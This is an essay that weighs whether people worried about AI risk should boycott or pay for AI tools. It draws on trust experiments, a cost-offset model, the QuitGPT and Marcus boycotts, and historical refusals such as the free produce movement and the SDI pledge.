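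Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested hypocrisy and excessive virtue in the same experiment. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who read about a woman recommending a renewable electricity plan, either as a leading scientist giving a talk or as a neighbour. In one version she hadn't signed up for the plan, used a lot of energy and ate a lot of meat. In a moderate version she had signed up, ate less meat than before and avoided flying when she could. In the strictest version she had signed up, ate no meat or cheese, never flew and had one of the most efficient homes in the country.

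| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility as scientist (−1 to +1) | Credibility as neighbour | Interest in plan, scientist (1 to 5) | Interest in plan, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Strict | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The strict lifestyle did not help Branner more than the moderate one did. Interest in the plan was slightly lower with the strict lifestyle, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Hypocrisy hurt the scientist more than the neighbour, perhaps because people hold experts to a higher standard. If the same is true of AI, a professional safety researcher has more reason to worry about looking inconsistent than a volunteer does.

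The experiment changed both Branner's general lifestyle and whether she had bought what she was recommending, so it can't show which of the two people objected to. When someone recommends a plan that costs only 10% more but hasn't bought it, listeners have an obvious reason to wonder what is wrong with the plan. An advocate for AI regulation who uses ChatGPT doesn't give them that reason to doubt regulation.

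Politicians seem aware of both risks. Faunalytics' *U.K. Politicians Hesitate To Show Off Low-Carbon Behaviors* summarises a study suggesting that politicians who talk about climate change could gain credibility by living low-carbon lives, but could also face a backlash from people who feel judged.

### Trust in people who admit using AI

Heavy users of AI also have a credibility problem. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trust someone less after learning that person used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor used AI for marking. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the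 work, or that a person had checked it, didn't remove the penalty. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate (Schilke and Reimann, 2025).

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, looks at why disclosing AI use can reduce trust. In their experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse where the managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Those told that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those told nothing about AI. They also thought his behaviour was less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first see AI use as unusual, and this prompts the other doubts. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes routine. But they measured these impressions without manipulating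 them, so the experiment doesn't establish the order.

People may care less about AI help with a table in a policy report than with something as personal as a dismissal letter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, found that only some kinds of AI disclosure reduced trust. Readers also wanted more transparency, even though it could make them trust an article less.

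To compare this roughly with the gains from AI, suppose that influence equals output multiplied by trust. An advocate who loses 20% of their readers' trust by disclosing AI use then needs a U of 1.25 to break even. The safety researcher in the earlier example, who split the week between coding, writing and thinking, had a U of about 1.33 and would have about 6% more influence. This calculation treats a survey rating as a quantity of influence, which it isn't. It also assumes that people read the extra output. If they don't, the advocate still loses trust.

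These experiments compare people who disclose AI use with people who say nothing about it. They don't test people who announce that they never use AI, so they can't show that an abstainer would gain trust by saying so. An abstainer who says nothing looks the same as a user who says nothing, until somebody exposes the user. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust even more than admitting to AI use, and an abstainer has no AI use to expose.

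Safety writers who publish on LessWrong must disclose text that a language model wrote and a person then edited, but generally not text that a person wrote with a model's help. *AI use policy for my essay writing* describes a writer who uses Claude for brainstorming, background research and checking the meanings of words, and who labels any sentence left exactly as the model wrote it. A writer who uses AI only for research can therefore keep most of the benefit without having to label the finished essay.

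### Advocacy groups and the charge of hypocrisy

It is unclear how much the staff and volunteers of PauseAI, MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI use AI, or how often critics have called them hypocrites for it. Their demands leave them less open to that charge than a climate researcher who tells people to save energy and then wastes it. PauseAI demands a halt to developing the most powerful systems, so a member can use an existing model to draft a leaflet without contradicting that demand. Paying for the model is harder to defend if subscriptions help fund the next one.

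Individuals have been open about such compromises. Ladish and Dickens told their readers that they paid for AI and explained how they were offsetting it. The forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* repeats an appeal to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, then discloses that the writer's organisation, OneDay Health, still uses OpenAI's model in a tool for making clinical decisions. Disclosing this invites the charge of hypocrisy, but it probably does less damage than having a critic reveal it first.

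Looking extreme may be a bigger problem for these groups than looking inconsistent. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a critic said that the group's protests made its cause seem "dumb/unnuanced/ridiculous" to onlookers who knew little about it. PauseAI answers that peaceful protests don't backfire. A protester who also refuses to use chatbots may strengthen the impression the critic describes, though neither the critic nor PauseAI was discussing abstention.

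### How far the climate findings apply to AI

The climate findings apply most directly to people who campaign for a boycott. Like the solar ambassadors, they ask others to do something, and their own choice shows whether they think it is worth doing. Someone who urges people to cancel ChatGPT while still paying for it would probably lose much of their audience.

The comparison is weaker for advocates of regulation. In the 2019 study, the researcher recommended a policy but also told the audience to use less energy at home, so wasting energy at home directly contradicted the talk. No participant read about a researcher who recommended only a policy. The 0.2-point loss of support is therefore probably close to the most an AI user would lose by calling for a treaty, unless people find using AI more objectionable than wasting energy. Many listeners may see no contradiction, because it takes several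 steps to explain how an AI subscription could contribute to a future catastrophe.

The audience is different too. Attari and colleagues surveyed members of the public, and they cite research showing that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. A legislator's adviser may care more about whether an advocate understands the technology than whether they pay for it.

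Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by having people read the same warning about AI from an expert who uses it daily, one who uses it only for safety research, or one who refuses to use it. The expert would call for either a boycott or a law. Attari and colleagues detected a 0.2-point difference in policy support with about 300 people per version. The researchers should also ask participants how well the expert seems to understand AI, since refusing to use it could make someone look more sincere but less knowledgeable.

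## Does refusing to pay for AI slow its development?

One person who gives up a $200-a-month AI subscription probably delays AI by about a second for each year they go without it. Millions of people refusing together could delay it more. But QuitGPT, the best-known boycott so far, encouraged people to switch to other AI companies, and its demands don't include slower development.

### From one subscription to a company's budget

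Nanda and TheoC did not estimate how much harm a subscription does. In 2025 Dickens built a model that gives a rough estimate of how much someone would need to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm from each dollar spent on a subscription.

1. A dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation. Anthropic raised money in 2025 at 36 times its revenue, but Dickens puts most of that down to hopes for future products and uses 7, a typical figure for startups. The dollar therefore adds $7.
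2. A higher valuation lets the company raise more capital. Dickens expects companies to raise 5–20% of their valuation and spend it. At 10%, they spend an extra $0.70.
3. Dickens expected AI companies to spend $66 billion in total in 2026. The extra $0.70 is about one part in 94 billion of that.
4. Cancelling the harm from all this spending would also cost something. Dickens guesses that the safety field spends $30–100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which gives a range of $300 million to $10 billion. At $1.7 billion, which is about six times the bottom of the range and a sixth of the top, the subscriber's share is about $0.02.

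As a formula:

donation per dollar = V × R × H / T

V is the valuation added by a dollar of revenue, R is the fraction of valuation that companies raise and spend, H is the yearly cost of cancelling the harm, and T is total spending by AI companies.

Dickens's own answers are higher, with a median of $0.06 and a mean of $0.87. Because the inputs are uncertain, the model repeats the calculation with many different values. It multiplies the inputs together, so a few results are very large because several inputs are high at once, and these pull up the mean. For example, nine results of $0.06 and one of $8.16 would give the same median and mean. The mean is the better figure for someone who wants their donation to cover the harm on average, since the rare bad cases account for most of the harm.

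The ranges stated in the post are too narrow to produce these answers. With V at 7, the highest possible result is $0.21, so the underlying model must use wider ranges. The spending figure also seems to be wrong. Dickens lists $63 billion raised by three companies and assumes that they account for half of AI spending and that the money lasts 18 months. That works out to $84 billion a year, which would lower the mean to about $0.68.

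The model also leaves out the subscriber's dollar itself. After paying to serve the customer, the company can spend what remains of that dollar on research. Counting the whole dollar would raise the extra spending in the example from $0.70 to $1.70.

### The model with 2026 figures

AI companies are spending far more than Dickens expected. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $10.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.5 billion in the third, or about $56 billion a year at that rate. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 spending as $34 billion. If OpenAI spends the same amount in 2026 and the two companies account for half the industry's spending, the industry will spend about $180 billion that year. This estimate is probably too low, since OpenAI's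 costs have been rising quickly.

Higher spending makes each dollar a smaller share of the total. If nothing else changes, Dickens's mean falls from $0.87 to $0.32 and the median to about $0.02.

Valuations have also risen. Nolan (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, that Anthropic was expected to go public at a value of $1.5–2 trillion. That is 22 to 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, well above the multiple of 7 that Dickens used. Dickens's estimate for capital has held up better. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026) reports in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* that OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $65 billion in their latest rounds. These sums were about 14% and 7% of each company's value afterwards, both within Dickens's range of 5–20%.

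The table reruns the simple version of the calculation, with R at 10% throughout.

| V | Total spending, T | Cost of cancelling the harm, H | Donation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $66 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.02 |
| 7 | $180 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.007 |
| 25 | $180 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.02 |
| 25 | $180 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.004 |
| 25 | $180 billion | $10 billion | $0.14 |

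The answer depends most on the cost of cancelling the harm. It changes 33-fold across Dickens's range for that cost, and fourfold across the range for capital raised. The cost of cancelling the harm is also the input with the least evidence behind it, and Dickens admits to having "no clue" what the right figure is.

There is also a good argument against holding H fixed. If companies that spend nearly three times as much also do nearly three times as much harm, cancelling that harm should cost more too, and the answer returns to about its original value. With V at 25, the donation reaches $0.87 if cancelling the harm costs about $63 billion a year. Some people think no amount of money could make the companies' work safe, in which case no donation is large enough. Dickens agrees that money alone couldn't make it safe, but assumes it could so that the model gives an answer.

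Estimating time instead avoids this input. A $200-a-month plan brings in $2,400 a year. With V at 25 and R at 10%, the company spends an extra $6,000, which is one thirty-millionth of $180 billion. If progress is proportional to spending, the subscription brings AI forward by about one second a year. A million subscriptions would bring it forward by 12 days. The real effect is probably smaller, since doubling a research budget doesn't usually double the rate of progress.

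Even one second may matter. If everyone on Earth dies one second sooner, humanity loses about 250 years of life. With a 10% chance of that happening, the expected loss is 25 years, which is a lot for one subscription. This supports TheoC's point that a tiny share of an enormous catastrophe can still be serious. But the same arithmetic favours paying if AI is more likely to save lives than to end them, and it does not account for what the subscriber does with the tool.

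### Do AI companies need the money?

The obvious reply to Dickens is that AI companies already have plenty of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, so it won't cancel a training run because one customer stops paying $2,400 a year.

Computing power may be harder for Anthropic to get. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than computing power bought through multi-year deals. Some LessWrong users have suggested that paying customers might even slow research by using computing power that researchers want. This could be true for a few months, but customers' money also helps the company buy more computing power later.

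The counterargument is that companies have this money because investors expect them to grow. In 2025, OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and spent almost three times that much. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is six times the money it has available, so it depends on future customers and investors to pay the rest.

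Investors also watch revenue growth closely. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, yet Fortune's headline was that growth had slowed. Revenue had grown 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before.

If a million customers on $200-a-month plans had left for that quarter, Anthropic would have lost $600 million in revenue and grown by 41% instead. Losing a million customers on $20 plans would have lowered its growth by only half a percentage point. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue that quarter, and it still planned to list at a valuation of well over a trillion dollars. The argument about investors is therefore a reason to think that a very large boycott could matter. It adds little to the importance of one cancellation, because Dickens's model already includes the effect on valuation.

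### What the researcher gives up

Suppose a safety researcher produces $150,000 worth of work a year with AI, and U is 1.4, the lowest of the median answers in METR's survey of technical workers. Without AI, the researcher would produce $150,000/1.4, or about $107,000 worth of work a year, which is about $43,000 less.

At $0.87 per dollar, offsetting a $200-a-month plan costs about $2,100 a year. With the $2,400 annual fee, using AI costs about $4,500, so the researcher comes out more than $38,000 ahead.

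This result holds even if the figures are somewhat off. Using AI is still worthwhile at any U above about 1.03, or at U = 1.4 with an offset of up to $17 per dollar, which is 19 times Dickens's mean. The result is more sensitive to how much the researcher spends on AI. Someone who runs agents for $1,900 a month would pay nearly $43,000 a year including the offset, and would only break even at U = 1.4.

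The comparison assumes that a dollar's worth of the researcher's work does as much for safety as a dollar donated. Some of the extra work may be useless or help AI companies build more capable systems. If only a quarter of it benefits safety and the rest is harmless, the gain falls to about $10,700, which is still more than the cost. Some forum users argue that the safety field needs people more than money. If they are right, a donation would achieve less than the model assumes and the researcher's work would be worth more, which would probably strengthen the case for using AI.

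It also assumes that the only alternative to paying is working without AI. But a researcher who can get most of the benefit from a free tool loses much less by refusing to pay.

The estimate in seconds implies that a thousand researchers on $200 plans would bring AI forward by about 17 minutes a year. Their subscriptions would still benefit safety if the extra work they made possible helped more than a 17-minute delay. That seems likely for several hundred extra researchers' worth of work, unless the work does nothing to reduce the danger.

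Some people would reject the comparison whatever the numbers were. If paying a reckless company is wrong in itself, giving money to charity doesn't make it right. One forum user compared paying to an animal activist eating factory-farmed meat because the time saved goes to helping animals. Dickens, who chose to offset, is undecided about whether people have a duty to avoid doing harm even when they can make up for it.

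People who care only about consequences object instead that offsetting is irrelevant, because if a donation to a safety charity does a lot of good, they should make it whether or not they subscribe. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the least dangerous AI company may also see no harm in paying it, and so nothing to offset. Dickens suspects that speeding up Anthropic is bad, but isn't confident.

### QuitGPT

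QuitGPT began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. Its organisers told the non-profit Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that the donation made them angry. Their first Instagram post about it got 20 million views.

The campaign grew at the end of February 2026 because of a dispute over military AI. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons and lost its contract. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, but many users were still angry.

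QuitGPT wants OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by big technology companies. It also wants OpenAI to ban the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement" and will end the boycott once they can verify that OpenAI has met these demands. OpenAI could do everything they ask and still develop more powerful AI as fast as before.

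The campaign's own figures are hard to interpret. By early March it said more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) notes that this included people who had only shared its messages. The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have made up about 0.5% of the more than 900 million weekly users reported in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

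The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 people to cancel subscriptions, lowering OpenAI's value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org hasn't verified either figure. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, and $1.5 billion is 31 times that. OpenAI's valuation early in 2026 was about 30 times its annual revenue, so the organisers may have multiplied the lost revenue by that ratio. Even if their estimate is right, the loss is only about 0.2% of the $730 billion at which investors had valued the company.

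Applied to 200,000 cancellations, the method used for one subscription gives an AI delay of about six hours a year, assuming none of the money goes to OpenAI's competitors.

App data give a better idea of what users did, though only for the first few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, an app-tracking company. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before, but if few people normally uninstall the app, even four times as many may be a tiny share of its users. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday, but was then only 2% lower than in the previous week. Worldwide use rose by 3% on Monday.

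The boycott may have had more effect on OpenAI's conduct. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, which would partly meet one of QuitGPT's demands. But OpenAI was also facing bad publicity, unhappy employees and a rival that had just won praise for refusing, so we can't tell how much the boycott contributed.

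A smaller part of the campaign, petitioning institutions to cancel their contracts, may reduce OpenAI's revenue more efficiently. At the University of Edinburgh, an organiser gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that QuitGPT says is worth over a million dollars a year. More than 4,000 people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions to remove that much revenue. If the petition succeeded, each signature would therefore have the same effect as about eight cancelled subscriptions.

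### When boycotts work

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argued for joining QuitGPT in *Quit ChatGPT*, a widely shared Guardian article. He thought the great boycotts succeeded because they asked people to do something easy, such as buying a different brand of coffee, and enough people did it. Cancelling ChatGPT is easy too. Bregman (2026) also thought OpenAI was vulnerable, because it was on track to lose $14 billion that year and its market share was collapsing.

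In a LinkedIn post, Bregman compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which focused on one bus company in one city. Though narrow, the boycott was hard on Black residents, who walked or shared cars for more than a year. The buses were finally desegregated after a US Supreme Court ruling. The residents' persistence may have persuaded people partly because it was so difficult.

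OpenAI was also less fragile than Bregman suggested. Its monthly revenue doubled to $2 billion during 2025 even as its market share fell, because the whole market was growing. By June 2026 it had raised $122 billion and was preparing to go public at a value of about $1 trillion. QuitGPT responded to the reported listing that month with a new statement, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. A company trying to sell shares has more reason than usual to worry about reports that customers are leaving.

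Media attention may matter more to a boycott's success than lost sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention. This fits OpenAI's response, which came within days, long before the company could have known how much revenue it would lose. It also means that a safety researcher who quietly cancels a subscription contributes very little to a boycott, while one who helps to publicise it may contribute something even if they keep using AI. Critics might then accuse them of hypocrisy, though.

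Scott Galloway, a professor and podcaster who runs a broader campaign to cancel subscriptions to technology companies, is less optimistic than Bregman. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that most economic strikes don't work and that one-day strikes are "more cinematic than they are effective". The campaign estimated on its website that it had cost the companies $248 million a year. Fortune didn't verify that figure, which is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

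### Switching companies and leaving the market

Bregman's argument relies on people having another AI service to switch to. That makes a boycott easier to join but much less likely to slow AI. When someone moves a $20-a-month subscription from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI loses $240 a year and Anthropic gains it, so total spending on AI barely changes.

Many of those who left ChatGPT probably switched to Claude. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time, and Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions had risen 28% one day and 25% the next at the end of February. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow a lot by gaining even a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

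In a small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools altogether. If boycotters divided in the same way, 58% of the lost subscriptions would go to competitors, and the six-hour delay from 200,000 cancellations would shrink to about two and a half hours. But people answering a question about prices may not behave like people angry about a weapons contract, and QuitGPT's supporters had just heard a lot of praise for Claude.

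Switching can still be useful to someone who wants companies to behave better, because it rewards a company for refusing a contract and shows its rivals that the same choice could win them customers. But it might also speed up AI development if it gives a smaller company enough money to compete, or makes the leading company release new models sooner to win customers back. Anyone who fears a race between companies has reason to worry about that, even if they prefer the company they are switching to.

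### Marcus's boycott of generative AI

*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) asks people to leave the market instead. The September essay argues that the leading AI companies are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the US government has a serious plan to deal with it. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and says the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

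Marcus doesn't think extinction is likely, arguing that people are too widely spread and too resilient for machines to kill them all. In the essay, Marcus worries more about AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Marcus blames the unreliability of language models, which are often right but sometimes fail in baffling ways, and which companies have connected to the internet anyway. Someone can therefore support this boycott without believing that AI will become superintelligent.

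Marcus would prefer the government to act and presents the boycott as a last resort. It would end when the companies "get their house in order", which means making AI that people can trust to follow instructions. This demand is much harder to meet than QuitGPT's. OpenAI could announce tomorrow that its executives will stop giving money to Trump, but no company knows how to make a language model completely reliable. It also isn't clear who would decide when a model was reliable enough. Companies have less reason to give in to a boycott if they don't know what would end it.

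The main objection Marcus expects is that China would keep developing AI. He quotes the commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who calls it meaningless for the US to regulate itself while China advances. Marcus's answer is to make a deal with China. A treaty would meet the objection, but only governments can sign one, and until they do, an American boycott would mostly hurt American companies. Supporters of a boycott could reply that a government is more likely to seek a treaty if many voters have already shown that they will give up AI, although votes and donations might show this more clearly.

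People who join a total boycott also lose much more than people who join QuitGPT. Switching costs almost nothing, while the researcher with U = 1.4 who follows Marcus loses $43,000 worth of work a year. The people most worried about AI seem likely to join first, and if they do, the safety field will bear most of the early losses.

### Pledges that depend on numbers

People can reduce that disadvantage with a conditional pledge, promising to stop paying for AI only once a certain number of others have made the same promise. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work in a similar way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. People who sign a conditional pledge lose nothing until the boycott is big enough to have a chance of working, whereas someone who refuses unconditionally bears the full disadvantage from the first day, even if nobody else ever joins.

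QuitGPT and Marcus set different conditions. Their boycotts end when companies change, but anyone who joins is supposed to stop using the products straight away.

A pledge would need a very high threshold to slow AI noticeably. Suppose it takes effect once ten million people with $20-a-month subscriptions have signed. They pay $2.4 billion a year in total, so by the earlier method, their refusal would delay AI by about 12 days for each year it lasted. Ten million is 50 times the number of people QuitGPT says have cancelled because of it. The estimate leaves out the possibility that investors would overreact to ten million customers leaving at once. It also assumes that everyone keeps their promise. Signing requires no immediate sacrifice, and by the time the pledge took effect, many signers might depend on AI too much to give it up.

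Reaching the threshold wouldn't necessarily protect the safety field's influence, either. Take the earlier example of 100 worried and 100 unworried analysts, all with U = 2. If a pledge takes effect at 120 signatures and all the worried analysts sign along with 20 of the others, the worried group writes 100 reports a month and the unworried group writes 180. The worried group's share falls to 36%, lower than if only a few of its members had refused.

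The pledge could instead require 50 signatures from each group. Both would then write 150 reports, and neither would gain an advantage. But analysts who don't worry about AI have little reason to sign, so the pledge might never take effect. Legal limits on the most powerful models would apply to both groups without requiring those analysts to volunteer.

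## What happened when earlier groups refused a technology on principle?

Refusal alone seldom stopped a technology. It achieved more when the refusers had something their opponents wanted, as American physicists did in the 1980s, or when they built a replacement, as free software programmers did. Many refusers also gave up less of their ability to do their work than a safety researcher does by refusing AI.

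### Goods made by enslaved people

Members of the free produce movement refused to buy anything enslaved people had grown or made. Sugar and cotton aren't technologies in the usual sense, but their reasoning was close to that of people who won't pay for AI. A pamphlet from about 1850 traced the money paid for a bag of sugar from the grocer back to the slaveholder, much as Dickens traced a subscription fee to a company's research budget.

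Holcomb's *Moral Commerce*, a history of the movement, gives estimates of 300,000 to 500,000 participants in the British sugar boycott of 1791–92, or 3–5% of Britain's population of about ten million. At the American movement's height, five or six thousand people tried to buy only goods made by free labour, though a campaign newspaper claimed in 1847 that 10,000 Quakers did so.

The British campaigners mostly asked people to give up just sugar, and their pictures of it stained with blood made eating it seem disgusting as well as wrong. The Americans tried to give up cotton, rice, coffee and indigo too, which meant finding out where almost everything in the house came from. Many of them also treated complete abstinence as proof of sincerity. Holcomb thinks this absolutism drove away other abolitionists, including William Lloyd Garrison, the best-known antislavery editor in the country.

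Substitutes for slave-made goods existed, but they were scarce and often expensive. Lydia White opened a free-labour shop in Philadelphia in 1830 and soon had orders from as far away as Michigan and Vermont, but she often couldn't fill them. She told Garrison that it was "truly mortifying" to have so little to send. The American Free Produce Association later raised nearly $400 and recruited a couple in North Carolina to buy cotton from farmers who didn't use slaves. Holcomb recounts that the couple struggled to persuade farmers and often had to charge more than the market price. By early 1840 the association had bought just over 1,300 pounds of cotton, while the country grew hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A Quaker group in Philadelphia did better, producing 60,000 yards of cloth in 1847.

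Boycotting cotton was mostly an inconvenience for abolitionists. Lucretia Mott, a Quaker preacher and leading abolitionist, wore wool in winter and linen or silk in summer, according to *The Boycott's Abolitionist Roots* (Blackmore, 2019). Her husband left the cotton trade to deal in wool. None of this made Mott a slower writer or a worse speaker. Someone who refused all cotton would have had more trouble, because papermakers used cotton rags and the movement depended on newspapers and pamphlets.

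Other abolitionists worried that the free-produce boycott took up too much attention. Samuel May, a minister, compared using it as a main weapon against slavery to "bailing out the Atlantic with a spoon", although he had tried for years to avoid slave-made goods himself. In 1850 the Black abolitionist Henry Highland Garnet went to Britain to promote the boycott. Garrison's allies opposed the tour because they feared it would draw support away from more effective tactics. Holcomb judges the tour a success, since it led to 26 new free-produce societies by the end of January 1851. But the movement had nearly collapsed by the depression of 1857.

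O'Donnell notes in *'There's Death in the Pot!'* that most historians agree the boycott had little impact. Ruth Nuermberger, who wrote an earlier history of the movement, blamed its failure on human nature, saying that only "the conscientious few" would deny themselves voluntarily. Holcomb accepts this but thinks sales are the wrong measure. In her view, the campaigners made it impossible to be fully neutral about slavery and invented a kind of consumer activism that people still use. She adds in her lecture *George W. Taylor, a Practical Antislavery Man* that Taylor's free-produce shop in Philadelphia became a meeting point for abolitionists.

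These effects are real but hard to measure, and the campaigners didn't know how much they had achieved. In the 1840s the Philadelphia group wrote to Thomas Clarkson, an elderly veteran of the British campaign, to ask whether the sugar boycott of 1791–92 had helped end the slave trade.

### Two scientists who refused alone

After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly published his letter in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima scientists could no longer treat sharing information as innocent, and said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

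Wiener knew that his refusal wouldn't stop the missile project. The paper belonged to a government agency, and the company could get a copy with enough effort, so he called his refusal a protest "pro forma". He valued the chance to raise the question in public. He sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide in advance what they would do. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also cancelled a talk at a conference on calculating machines because the military had paid for it, and the cancellation made national news.

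Wiener was already famous and kept his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so he could refuse without ending his career. Critics attacked the logic of his refusal. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called it honourable but of "limited utility", and thought that people with lower moral standards than Wiener's had argued more consistently. There is no sign that the letter delayed any missile, but it is better remembered than the criticism. It gave Kurt Vonnegut the idea for a short story, and Triclot's later study, *Norbert Wiener’s politics and the history of cybernetics*, opens with it.

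The physicist Joseph Rotblat gave up more when he left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to go home to Britain. Security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. In *Rotblat Account* he says that he easily disproved it, but that the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

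Holdren's *Retrospective* describes Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The project tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed for Britain. His colleagues didn't know why he had left, so his departure couldn't set an example for them.

Rotblat asked others who shared his original motive why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people, who had qualms, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

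Joseph Rotblat's influence came after he left the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics, helped to found an association of British atomic scientists, and organised an exhibition on nuclear energy that toured by train. He then helped to start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Leaving the project gave him moral authority, and working at Los Alamos, its weapons laboratory, had taught him about plans for the hydrogen bomb. Someone who had refused to join in 1943 would have avoided working on the bomb, but would have had less inside knowledge to share.

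### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to design a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. A new office within it offered grants to universities, and announced in 1985 that the response had been "immediate and overwhelming".

Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois replied with a petition whose signers promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. An early version printed in Physics Today in July 1985 said the programme depended on scientists' participation. A longer version quoted by the American Physical Society also argued that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a dubious project while its supporters were trying to win over Congress.

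By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the SDI boycott pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Nadis (1988), in *After the Boycott*, an article in an activist magazine, put the American total at more than 7,000, including 19 Nobel laureates and 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that three quarters of Princeton's physics faculty signed.

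Most signers probably gave up little by pledging, since many had never worked on missile defence and had other sources of funding. A Berkeley physicist who supported the boycott told Nadis that signing a petition was "relatively easy". Refusing was harder for people whose work was closer to the subject. Harrison Barrett left optical computing after 20 years because the field had become so dependent on military interest. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Critics also risked losing Pentagon funding, even for basic research, since a senior official told the Senate that he didn't much want to fund researchers who spoke out against the department's aims.

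Scientists at government and industrial laboratories generally couldn't choose who funded their projects, so for some of them signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Organisers wrote a separate letter for them, asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,100 people signed it. The campaign thus kept their support without asking them to refuse SDI work, which would have been a much greater sacrifice for them than for a professor with other grants.

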